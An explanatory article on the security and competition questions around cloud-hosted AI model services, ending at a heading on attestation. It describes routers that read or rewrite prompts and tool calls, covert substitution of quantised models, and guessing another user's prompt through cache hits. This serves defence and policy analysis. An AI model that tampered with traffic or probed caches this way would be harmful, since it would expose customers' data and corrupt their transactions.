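# Cloud-hosted AI models: security and interoperability

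## How a cloud-hosted AI model answers a request

A cloud-hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and customers use it over a network. This arrangement is called a *model service*, and the company that runs it is the *provider*, whether or not it also built the model. Most organisations that use large language models (systems that write text by predicting it one piece at a time) get them this way, because developers do not release many of the strongest models for customers to run themselves, and large models need expensive hardware. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company PayPal uses such services. As of September 2026, PayPal's staff and applications exchanged roughly 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a day with more than 100 models.

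The customer of a model service cannot see which model answered, who read the request or whether anyone altered the answer, which is a security problem. Customers may also become dependent on one company, because an application that works with its service may not work with another's. Competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US are examining whether the largest cloud companies profit from this dependence. The two problems are connected, because some of those companies reply that opening their systems would make them less secure.

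### From the shopper to the model and back

A furniture shop, for example, might have a support assistant on its website. A shopper writes that a table from order 5512 arrived with a broken leg and asks for a refund. The assistant is ordinary software that the shop controls, but the model it uses is hosted in the cloud.

The application first builds a request. *Prompt caching*, a 2026 documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives sample requests that contain an access key, the name of a model, a "system prompt" with standing instructions, and the messages so far. The shop's system prompt would hold its refund policy. The application would add the shopper's order record and a list of tools, which are actions the application can carry out when the model's output calls for them, such as issuing a refund. It sends the whole conversation again at every turn because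 the model retains nothing from the previous one. The access key is a secret string that identifies the account to bill, so anyone who copies it can run up charges on the shop's account.

The request may go straight to the provider or first to a *router*, an intermediary that forwards requests to one or more model services. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router checks the caller, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts the tokens. Routers are attractive because they let users reach many models through one address with one key.

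A company can run its own router, as PayPal does. Applications there hold only an internal credential, which the router exchanges for the provider's key. The router also checks whether the caller may use that model and has budget left. For sensitive uses, a further filter looks for personal and payment data. It can block the request, black out the data, or replace each value with a realistic stand-in of the same format and put the original back into the answer. If the furniture shop's assistant used this kind of replacement, the model would work on an invented card number while the shopper saw the real one. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection is probabilistic, so some sensitive values may still get out.

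At the provider, a gateway checks the key and the account's usage limits. The provider may also add its own text. For example, OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, places a hidden system message before the customer's instructions. The request also goes through safety filters. Anthropic runs automated checks, called classifiers, on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, covering everything the model reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop an answer before it begins or partway through. A refusal arrives as a normal response, not as an error. If it comes before any output, the response is empty, and a support assistant that checks only for errors would show the shopper a blank message.

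Filters can also change which model answers a request, even on the developer's own service. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe this practice publicly. Customers of Anthropic's programming interface can choose to have a second Claude model take over after a refusal, and the response then names the model that answered. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors in early 2026 rerouted high-risk requests in the coding tool Codex from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

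The request then reaches the processors, which many customers share. OpenAI chooses a machine partly based on its current load. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software samples one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The text travels back through the same stops. If it contains a tool call, the application carries it out, for example by refunding 240 euros for order 5512.

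### Where the text is readable

Ordinary web encryption, the technology behind the padlock in a browser, protects data only while it travels over a connection between two machines. It stops anyone in between from reading the traffic and lets the receiving machine detect any changes made on the way. A router is designed to end the application's encrypted session and open a separate one to the provider, so, as Xie and colleagues point out, the prompt, the tool calls and the answer all exist in plain text inside the router.

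Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model, and they found some routers exploiting this gap. Besides routers, the path can include logging components and software that inserts default settings or policy text, according to *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing answers.

| Stop | Operator | What the operator can read | What the operator can change |
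|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The shop | Everything | Everything, including which tool calls go ahead |
| Router, if there is one | The shop or an outside company | Prompt, order record, tool calls, answer | The request, the choice of model, the answer |
| Provider's gateway and filters | The provider | The same | Extra instructions, a refusal, a different model |
| Processors | The provider, sometimes on another company's hardware | The same, during the computation | The model, its numerical precision, the answer |
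| Connections between stops | Network companies | Size and timing of messages | Nothing unnoticed, though they can delay or cut the traffic |

Text can also stay readable after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for at least 30 days on every platform that sells these models, and customers cannot opt for zero retention.

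### Five ways to buy access

The names in the operator column depend on where the shop buys access to the model. In the simplest case, the shop buys from the model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and deals with one company that built the model, runs it, filters the requests and sends the bill.

Large cloud platforms sell many of the same models, but the product name is a poor guide to which company handles the customer's text. Amazon's cloud company AWS, for example, sells Claude in two forms. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the infrastructure and is the sole "data processor", the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. In the similarly named product described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS handles sign-in and billing, but Anthropic runs the model and the text may leave AWS. AWS's published comparison lists both companies as data processors for that product.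 Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that customers can choose Microsoft's infrastructure or Anthropic's, and that Anthropic operates the service on both. Google Cloud offers one version managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the company that manages each version as its data processor. A shop that uses Claude through AWS can therefore truthfully promise its customers that "only AWS handles your data" if it uses Bedrock, but not if it uses the other product.

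A third source is a host that offers *open-weight models*, whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run them. Several hosts may offer the same model, each with its own hardware and settings. PayPal runs some open-weight models on machines inside its own network, so requests to those models do not go to an outside provider.

The shop could also buy from a router company such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many services and discloses where they go.

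The last group is *unauthorised resellers*, which sell access without the provider's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them "shadow APIs" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). It defines them as sellers that use their own credentials, get around the developer's regional restrictions and do not document where requests go. The study found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing. Eleven relied on open-source software that anybody can install to run a router. Honest and dishonest businesses can therefore use identical routing software, so customers have to judge a service by whether it has the provider's permission and what it discloses.

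### Cheaper numbers and reused prompts

Running a large model is expensive, and providers can cut costs in ways the customer does not see. One is *quantisation*, which means storing the model's numbers at lower precision. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, which fill about 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each and about 405 at 8 bits. Storing them at 8 bits requires rounding, since 8 bits can distinguish only 256 values. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a quantised model keeps much of its ability but produces slightly different probabilities. Selling a quantised model openly is fine, but selling it under the name of the full-precision model is *model substitution*, which means serving a different or altered model under the advertised name.

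Because the software draws tokens at random, even an unchanged model can word the same reply differently twice, so a shopper would hardly notice a switch to a quantised copy. Smaller differences show up in *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the assistant has written "Your refund will arrive within five" and the model gives "working" a probability of 0.60 and "days" 0.30. The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.20. A quantised copy might give "working" 0.58, or −0.54 as a logarithm, and the shopper would most likely read the same sentence. Logarithms are convenient because adding them up over all the tokens in an answer gives the log-probability of the whole answer. In a survey from March 2025, Cai and colleagues recorded that OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic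 and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

Providers can also save computation through *prompt caching*, which means storing processed prompts for reuse. Before answering, a model converts the prompt into large arrays of numbers called key-value tensors. The furniture shop's prompt opens with the same refund policy for every shopper, so the provider can keep the tensors for that opening and process only what follows. The match must be exact from the first token onward, so a changing timestamp at the top of the prompt would prevent reuse. For its models from GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens, keeps the result for at least 30 minutes, and charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store it. For most of these models, each reuse then costs a tenth of the normal price. Ten requests with the same opening therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once,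 instead of 10 times. Anthropic keeps the result for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price.

The model writes a new answer for each request, so caching does not give one shopper another's reply. However, it does leave data derived from the prompt on a shared machine after the request ends. OpenAI does not share caches between organisations, and Microsoft does not share them between subscriptions to its Azure cloud. OpenAI suggests that an organisation use separate cache keys for separate users, because someone who submits guesses at another user's prompt and watches for cache hits could learn what that user sent.

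### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort failures by the security property they violate. *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can read the data. The shop loses confidentiality if an employee of an outside routing company copies shoppers' names and addresses from the traffic.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the model, the request or the answer without permission. It fails if an intermediary rewrites the tool call so that the 240 euros go to a different account, even if every connection on the path was properly encrypted.

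*Availability* means that the service works when its users need it. If the shop's own router breaks down on the busiest day of a sale, shoppers get error messages, even though no one has read or changed any data.

Protecting security can reduce availability. PayPal's router rejects requests when its access controls are down, and it does not send a request if a required check for sensitive data cannot finish. Only traffic measurement can fail without stopping requests. Sasidharan and colleagues nonetheless report availability of 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A smaller company that copied these rules without PayPal's spare capacity in several regions should expect more downtime.

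### Working together and moving away

*Interoperability* is the ability of services from different companies to work together. Each large developer has its own format for requests, so an assistant built for OpenAI's format cannot use Google's Gemini models unless someone changes its code or translates its requests. PayPal's router converts each request into a common intermediate format, then into the target model's format. Five formats therefore need five translators, whereas direct conversion between every pair would need twenty. Some features are harder to translate. When Gemini calls a tool, it attaches a signature that the application must return at the next turn, but some applications discard fields they do not recognise. PayPal's engineers worked around this by putting the signature inside the tool call's identification number, which applications have to return anyway.

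*Portability* is the ability to move data and applications from one service to another. Suppose the furniture shop has an account with Anthropic and decides to buy through Claude Platform on AWS instead. The two services are highly interoperable, since the model names and request format stay the same. But the shop gets a new, separate account, and Anthropic states that access keys, workspaces and settings do not carry over from the old one. Enough of these obstacles create *lock-in*, where a customer depends on a provider because leaving is too difficult or expensive.

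Whichever route the shop picks, other companies operate most of the path, so the shop cannot observe most of it directly. People disagree about who should guarantee that the service is safe. Some think the provider should answer for the whole service, since it controls the machines and sees attacks on all its customers. Others think a better safeguard is a market in which customers can replace any service that lets them down, with the help of competition law if necessary. Some engineers would trust neither and want *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software is running, so that customers can check for themselves.

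## The case for leaving security to the provider

The argument for leaving security to the provider starts from the provider's control over the machines. Suppose that on a Friday night someone discovers a flaw in the software that runs the furniture shop's model. A provider that operates all the machines can fix it for every customer by Saturday, without the shop having to install anything. Because the provider handles many customers' traffic, it can notice an attack on one and protect the others. It also decides which accounts may connect and keeps customers separate from one another. If something goes wrong, the shop knows which company is responsible. On this view, a law that makes the provider open an interface gives it one more access point to protect, and other companies will then depend on that interface staying the same.

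The largest cloud companies have made parts of this case to two regulators. In January 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provisionally found that technical barriers and data-transfer fees were harming competition in cloud services. On 8 December the European Commission (2026) announced in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that AWS and Microsoft's Azure were the first cloud "gatekeepers", which places them under that law's special duties. Both proceedings concern cloud computing in general, including rented processors, storage and databases, so most of the companies' arguments are not specifically about AI models.

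### Which jobs the provider takes over

No cloud company offers to take over all of a customer's security. AWS (2025), replying to the CMA's provisional findings, uses databases to show where its own work stops. A customer who runs a database on a virtual server rented from AWS must manage the server, the database software, the data and the queries. If the customer instead pays for Amazon RDS, a managed database service, AWS installs and configures the server and the database, and provides systems for patching, backups and switching to a spare machine after a failure. The customer can then concentrate on how the database serves its application.

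With a model service, the provider takes on more of the security work. A shop that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock never sets up a server or a model. But it still has to keep its access key secret, choose which order records go into a prompt, and decide which tool calls its application carries out. If the application lets the assistant refund any amount to any account, AWS can't fix that with a patch. AWS does supply tools for the customer's share of the work, including Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about which people or systems may do what. The shop could use Cedar to let the assistant refund up to 100 euros and require an employee's approval above that, but someone at the shop has to write the rule.

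The provider's share of the security work may also be split between more than one company, as in Claude Platform on AWS. A shop with a security problem may then first have to work out whether AWS or Anthropic is responsible.

### Would open interfaces slow down security fixes?

AWS made the most explicit security argument in the UK case. The CMA had asked for comments on forcing cloud companies to publish their interfaces. In its response on technical barriers, AWS (2024) distinguished the interfaces that customers use, which it already publishes, from the internal ones that connect the parts of a service. It wrote that opening the internal ones would be "unnecessary, unworkable, and could cause considerable harm to customers", because it would significantly slow down updates, including security upgrades. The public version leaves out the next three paragraphs as confidential, so outsiders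 cannot judge how long the delays would be or which services they would affect. A footnote that remains points to examples of the vulnerabilities that unsecured interfaces can create.

While an interface is internal, AWS can change both ends of the connection on the same day. Once other companies' products rely on it, a sudden change breaks them, so those companies ask for stability. In the CMA's *Appendix W*, which summarises responses to possible remedies, one unnamed respondent asked for open interfaces to be as stable as possible, with advance notice of updates. Google suggested 12 months' notice of material changes. If a security fix required changing such an interface, the provider would have to choose between leaving the flaw open and breaking other companies' software.

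This drawback is real but limited. Many fixes correct the code behind an interface without altering the interface, and a rule could exempt urgent fixes from the notice period. The argument also applies much less to the interfaces that matter most for switching. The format of the furniture shop's requests is already public, and a rule could require providers to accept a common request format without making them open the internal connection between their safety filters and processors.

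AWS also warned that rivals could use exposed internal interfaces to reverse-engineer its services. Attackers might learn from the same information, but AWS made only a commercial argument, that companies would stop innovating if competitors could see how their successful products worked.

In its 2025 reply, AWS added that staying with one supplier can be more secure than changing regularly, and that an application spread over several clouds may be harder to secure and keep available. Yet in 2024 it had listed security and resilience among the "perceived benefits" of using several clouds. The two statements are compatible, because a second cloud can keep the shop's assistant running when the first fails but also gives the shop another set of accounts and permissions to manage. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the customer, so it is a weak reason for or against a general rule.

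Some customers share the providers' concern. One bank, identified in the CMA's files as Banking Provider 1, asked how new entrants would match the benefits of scale that large clouds offer, including security and resilience. Customers may well find it easier to leave a small cloud company, but if its security team is also small, attackers may find it easier to break in.

### Do customers already switch?

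The providers also have objections that don't depend on security risks. AWS says that its customers can already leave. It says that its main services use open protocols and data formats, and that it has to make its services work with other companies' products because it competes for each new application separately. It adds that few customers have used the free data transfer it has offered since March 2024 to those who leave. In an earlier response to the CMA, AWS (2024) said that few customers switch because they are happy with their current provider.

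The evidence fits other explanations too. The CMA thought that customers might not know about the free transfers, or that the programme's conditions might put them off. Amazon's *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers, but a retailer can run its payroll on one cloud and its website on another without being able to move either. AWS fairly complains that the CMA never said how much switching a healthy market would have. Without that benchmark, low switching doesn't show that customers are satisfied either. *AWS and Microsoft ordered to bring cloud services in line with DMA* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the European Commission disagreed with AWS and found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to change provider.

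### Useful differences and slow standards

AWS says that most of the difficulty of moving to another provider is "inherent", because companies compete by building different things. For example, some of Google's archive storage returns files in under 10 milliseconds, while AWS sells a slower, cheaper way to retrieve them in bulk. AWS argues that regulators should act only against "artificial" barriers, which do nothing to improve price, quality or innovation, and gives Microsoft's software licensing as an example.

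AWS says that automatic patching and backups are among the features that set Amazon RDS, its managed database service, apart from other databases, and that it would have to redesign the service if regulators made it remove such differences. A rule that made all managed databases identical could therefore make some of them less secure. However, AWS also says that customers can query RDS databases in SQL, a standard language, and move their data out with widely used tools. This suggests that regulators could standardise how customers access a service without standardising how the provider maintains it.

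Another complaint is that standards take too long. AWS cites an international standard on cloud interoperability and portability that took from August 2014 to November 2017 to develop and publish. A standard for model services that started in August 2023 and took equally long would have appeared in November 2026, after several generations of models. AWS also fears that companies would agree only on the little they have in common. In the CMA's *AWS hearing summary*, AWS says the EU's work on cloud standards may produce an "unhelpful de minimis standard".

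Amazon's storage service, S3, shows that a shared interface does not have to stop a product from changing. One cloud company told the CMA that the S3 interface had become a de facto standard, and AWS says that competitors can build software compatible with it, yet AWS has kept adding features to S3 for years. However, AWS was free to extend the interface whenever it liked, and a regulator's standard might not allow that. Vodafone sensibly told the CMA that standards could help with mature technologies such as basic computing and storage, where services change less. Model services are much less mature and change quickly.

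Microsoft and Google also objected to common rules, but they wanted different things. Microsoft asked the CMA to rely on open-source organisations, and was willing to make membership of one, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, compulsory for cloud providers. It thought broad principles might be worse than fixed standards, since companies would have to guess how an arbiter would interpret them. Google argued that market-wide remedies were disproportionate and could hamper innovation, and that no existing body had the independence and expertise to set standards for the whole industry. It wanted the CMA to deal with Microsoft's restrictions on Active Directory, the system many companies use to manage employees' sign-ins.

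### What the companies told the EU

The companies' public replies to the EU barely mention security. After the Commission's preliminary findings in June 2026, an AWS spokesperson said that designation risked "deterring future European investment and innovation", according to IT Pro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*. The spokesperson also said it would duplicate the Data Act, an EU law that already covers switching between clouds. Amazon's own article makes the same points at greater length and adds that, unlike search engines and app stores, cloud services are not gateways between businesses and consumers. The article's full title includes the word "resiliency", but it makes no argument about security.

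Two research organisations support parts of Amazon's case, also on grounds other than security. CSIS's *Brussels vs. Brussels* warns that the two EU laws differ on enforcement, timelines and data portability, and that the uncertainty could hold back construction of European data centres. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that the CMA examined the same two companies and preferred voluntary commitments to designation.

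After the final decision in December, Amazon said it would go to court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026). *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026), a fuller account that relies on other news reports, reports that Amazon warned of less investment, higher costs and slower access to AI. It mentions no security objection from either company. Google's security objections to EU interoperability demands concern Android, its phone operating system, not its cloud.

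| Company and case | Security arguments | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, UK | Opening internal interfaces would delay security upgrades; using several clouds can make applications harder to secure | Customers already switch; differences are innovations; free data transfer would reduce investment |
| Amazon, EU | None in its article or its reported replies | Less investment, higher costs, overlap with the Data Act |
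| Microsoft, UK | None in the CMA's summary | Open-source groups should lead; broad principles create uncertainty |
| Microsoft, EU | None in its reported reply | Leaving out Google distorts competition |
| Google, UK | None in the CMA's summary | Market-wide rules are disproportionate; the CMA should target Microsoft's restrictions |

AWS also cites security to defend its data-transfer fees, which it says reflect its investment in a "highly secure, reliable, and resilient" service (AWS, 2024). It later warned that if the CMA banned such fees for AWS and Microsoft alone, smaller competitors might feel obliged to drop theirs too and end up with fragile, less secure networks. But this argument is about who pays for security, and a regulator could address it by letting providers recover their costs. It gives no reason to think that connecting two clouds is dangerous.

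### What the providers would have to prove

Supporters of leaving security to the provider first have to show that providers protect integrity, so that the customer gets the advertised model and an unaltered answer. In a submission to a competition authority, AWS says that it builds its services to "industry-leading standards of security", but the submission is not a test of that. Measurements of what hosts actually serve, and records of how quickly providers have found and fixed flaws, would be better evidence. Even a very careful provider cannot assure the customer that a router left the answer unaltered unless there is a cryptographic check between the customer and the model.

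The claim that providers can watch for abuse is more convincing for model services, where the provider's safety filters can cover every request, than for computing power or storage. In arguing that it is not a gatekeeper, Amazon says it has no "visibility into" what business customers of those latter services offer to their own users. That may be good for privacy, but it limits how much misuse AWS can detect there.

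The second thing to prove is that openness adds risks nobody can manage. That would mean naming the interface, describing the attack, and explaining why sign-in checks, limits on each caller and an exemption for urgent fixes would not contain it. The companies' own conduct makes a blanket claim hard to defend. AWS publishes the S3 interface, and Google asked the CMA to make Microsoft share the information rivals need to connect to Active Directory, even though that system helps decide who can get into a company's computers. In its *Fact sheet* on its voluntary changes in the UK, Microsoft promises a process through which competing clouds can request new connections to Azure. It modelled the process on the one it runs for Windows under the Digital Markets Act, and will assess each request before responding. A provider can therefore open its systems and still check what it is connecting to.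 AWS's warning about internal interfaces is more specific and could well be right, but the evidence for it is in paragraphs the public cannot read.

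## The case for making cloud services open and replaceable

The furniture shop's provider would have a strong reason to fix security flaws quickly if the shop could move its assistant to another provider within a week. If moving would take a year, the shop would probably keep paying despite the flaws. Advocates of open, replaceable cloud services argue that a few companies hold most of the market and that customers find it expensive to leave them, so these companies lose little business when their security is poor. When one of them breaks down, everyone who depends on it loses service at once.

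Competition authorities have mostly concentrated on market power and barriers to switching providers. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025, recommended prioritising an investigation into whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status", which would place them under special UK rules. The CMA has since preferred voluntary commitments. Campaigners put more weight on the risk of many services failing at once. In Open Markets Institute Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, director Max von Thun says dependence on American cloud companies exposes Europe to "severe risks of service disruption and foreign interference".

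### A few large companies

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 61% of it went to three American companies, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Share of worldwide spending | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
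| Google | 13% | 16% |
| The three together | 63% (after rounding) | 61% |
| Total spending | $107 billion | $168 billion |

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* defines the market as rented computing infrastructure, platforms on which customers build applications, and provider-hosted private clouds. The definition does not list finished software such as email, and the market shares do not measure model services separately. According to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), the three companies' combined share had risen from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, so the latest figure returns it to its level three years earlier.

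Europe depends heavily on American cloud providers. In 2024, the major US providers held 65% of the European cloud infrastructure market, while European companies held 15% (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*).

These shares are high, but no company has a monopoly. AWS lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three, but these changes don't show that customers can switch easily. AWS's sales grew by 39% over the same year, so its share could have fallen without a single customer leaving. New applications can go to any cloud while old ones stay where they are. The case for intervention therefore depends more on the cost of switching than on market shares.

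It is also unclear whether AI makes the market more concentrated. The European Commission thinks that large investments in AI reinforce the position of AWS and Azure. But in the Synergy figures, Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, entered the top ten for the first time, with shares of 2% and 3%. AI could both strengthen the largest providers and bring in new ones, since Anthropic also sells its models through the three largest clouds.

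### Does the threat of leaving improve security?

The Commission found that AWS and Azure are hard to leave, and moving an AI application can also mean retesting its prompts. Even campaigners accept that many customers cannot leave for now. Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a European think tank, says it would be "totally impossible" for the UK government to quit Microsoft and Amazon tomorrow (Breese, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*).

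It is less certain that such customers get worse security. Neither the Commission's announcement nor the Open Markets Institute's statement offers evidence of this. The reasoning is plausible, because security costs money and a provider has less reason to spend it on customers who will stay anyway. But a provider with a bad reputation also loses new business, and there is a lot of it in this market, where quarterly spending rose by $61 billion in a year, more than a third of the 2026 total. Some of that growth comes from existing customers expanding their use, so providers face less pressure than they would if all of it came from new customers.

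Customers also won't leave a host over a problem they can't detect. The shop will notice if its assistant stops working, but it may never find out that a host copied its prompts or served a quantised model under the full model's name. If buyers can compare prices but not security, easy switching may favour a host that saves money on security. Making services replaceable should therefore improve price and reliability more than confidentiality and integrity, unless customers can also check what they are buying.

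### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Supporters of openness often cite the November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365, a package of office software that includes Outlook email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report, the outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and lasted 23 hours 50 minutes. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on 14 November, after clearing a backlog of email. Some customers had partial or intermittent access throughout.

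The cause was a defect in a July update to the gateway servers, which handle traffic entering the service. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect made tasks inside Windows compete for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processing power and memory. Microsoft had missed the problem in load testing because it tested mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was milder.

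Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted to the gateways that also handle email, and North American traffic was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled the load. Whenever one stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

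Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly remove a defect that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

The outage affected 74 countries. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) also lists large companies among those affected. In the UK, Breese reports, almost all NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals and other health services, had email outages. Some staff went back to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. Police forces could not receive crime reports online, and courts cancelled or delayed hearings. Ian Murray, the minister who answered for the government in Parliament, said that emergency departments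 had stayed open and that there were "no major critical service impacts". He admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious.

### Dependence, attacks and AI

The outage is good evidence of dependence, because one defect in one company's software disrupted hospitals, courts and police forces on the same day and none of them could repair it. The outage also affected Microsoft Defender, a security product. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports concerns about the delivery of critical security alerts. An organisation that buys its email and its security monitoring from one company may therefore lose both at once.

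Microsoft attributed the outage to a technical fault and ruled out a cyberattack, so the outage is not evidence that attackers find large clouds easier to break into. Microsoft also denied that AI had caused it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The defect was in the gateway servers, not in a model, but it still affected Copilot, which shows that people can lose an AI assistant because of a fault in ordinary network software.

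Von Thun called the outage a "sharp reminder of the dangers posed by tech concentration" when welcoming the EU's decision on AWS and Azure. But Azure is not on Microsoft's list of affected services, so the outage supports that decision only by analogy. It also can't show that smaller providers fail less often. Northern Ireland might offer a better test because its health service does not rely primarily on Microsoft, as Lowden and Pye (2026) note in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*. Researchers could compare how hospitals there and in England coped that day.

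### Would a second provider help?

Gese suggests spreading critical national infrastructure across at least a couple more cloud providers, so that hospitals and schools can get through the next Microsoft outage. This could mean that different hospitals use different providers, or that each hospital has a backup provider.

Hospitals that use different providers may lose as many hours in total as hospitals that share one, but not all at the same time. If 100 hospitals share a provider that fails for 24 hours once a year, they lose 2,400 hospital-hours, all on the same day. If ten providers each serve ten hospitals and fail just as often, but on different days, the hospitals still lose 2,400 hours. But at least 90 of them are working normally on any given day and can take urgent patients from the others. Roa Powell of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, told Breese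 that France is diversifying its suppliers for this reason.

A spare provider can also reduce total downtime. For example, two providers might each be down 0.1% of the time, or 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. If their failures are independent and the furniture shop's assistant can switch between them instantly, it is down only when both are, which is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of the year, or 32 seconds. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that stops both, those shared failures alone last 0.0001 of the year, or about 53 minutes, which is 100 times as long.

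The shop also needs a router to switch providers. A router as reliable as PayPal's would add about five minutes of downtime a year. If the main provider fails four times a year and the shop takes 15 minutes to notice each failure and switch, that adds another hour.

| Arrangement | Expected downtime a year |
|---|---|
| One provider | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Two providers, independent failures, instant switching | 32 seconds |
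| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared, instant switching | 53 minutes |
| The same, plus downtime of the router | 58 minutes |
| The same, plus 15 minutes to switch in each of four failures | About 2 hours |

With these assumptions, a second provider still cuts downtime by more than three-quarters, but not to as little as 32 seconds. The figures are illustrative. The November outage alone lasted almost three times as long as the yearly downtime assumed here for one provider.

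Two suppliers of AI models can easily share a cause of failure. If a shop buys Claude through both Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry, a fault in Anthropic's software could stop both, because Anthropic operates the model service in each. A government order could do the same, like the one that forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. Using models from two developers on two clouds would remove these particular shared causes, but the answers would differ more after a switch.

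Switching traffic can spread a failure. In Microsoft's outage, moving Teams traffic to another set of gateways helped trigger the defect, and rerouting then overloaded one server after another. Something similar could happen between companies if a provider failed and thousands of its customers sent their requests to the same competitor. The shop would need to reserve capacity with its second provider, and probably pay for it.

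The shop also has to protect a second access key, negotiate a second contract covering its shoppers' data, and maintain a second request format. Whenever it changes its refund policy, it has to test the new prompt on both models. A second provider improves availability, but it also gives attackers a second place to steal shoppers' data. If each company has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one has a breach is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%.

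If all this work costs the shop 20,000 euros a year and prevents 6.8 hours of downtime, it pays off only when an hour without the assistant costs more than about 2,900 euros. A small furniture shop would probably do better to have staff answer shoppers by phone until the service returns. A second system is much easier to justify for a hospital's urgent referrals, but staff also need a practised paper procedure in case both systems fail.

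### Are large providers safer?

However, customers who leave a large provider may end up with a less secure one, as one bank told the CMA. Powell, who wants the UK to depend less on foreign suppliers, concedes that there "isn't necessarily a British version" good enough for the public sector to buy. If the ten small providers in the hospital example failed twice as often as the large one, the hospitals would lose 4,800 hours a year instead of 2,400. Spreading the hospitals across several providers might still be worthwhile, but patients would face more frequent disruption.

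On the other hand, Microsoft's size did not prevent the November outage. The company had tested the update and run it worldwide for more than three months without noticing the defect, and its automated recovery was not designed for such a broad failure. A single incident can't show whether large or small providers are safer. That would require comparing how often each group suffers breaches and outages and how quickly it fixes flaws, adjusted for the number and kind of customers. Neither AWS's claim to industry-leading security nor the Open Markets Institute's warning about concentration is based on such a comparison.

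The case for replaceable services holds even if small providers are less secure, because customers can switch between large ones. A shop that leaves AWS could move to Google, which also has a large security team. The security of large providers is therefore a poor argument against letting customers leave one, though it is a good argument against forcing them to use small providers.

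## The case for hardware proof of what was run

Suppose the furniture shop suspects its host of serving a quantised model, so it moves to another host that advertises the same model at full precision. The shop still only has a company's word for which model is answering its shoppers. Supporters of hardware proof think trusting a good provider and trusting a competitive market both have this weakness. Reputation and competition affect how a company usually behaves, but the shop wants evidence about a specific request, such as the message about order 5512.

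Their solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The shop can't see the processor, so it also needs attestation to show which software the processor is running. In a later version of their study of model substitution, Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only tests of a service are unreliable, and that protected hardware can prove a model's integrity with a modest loss of speed.

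### How attestation works

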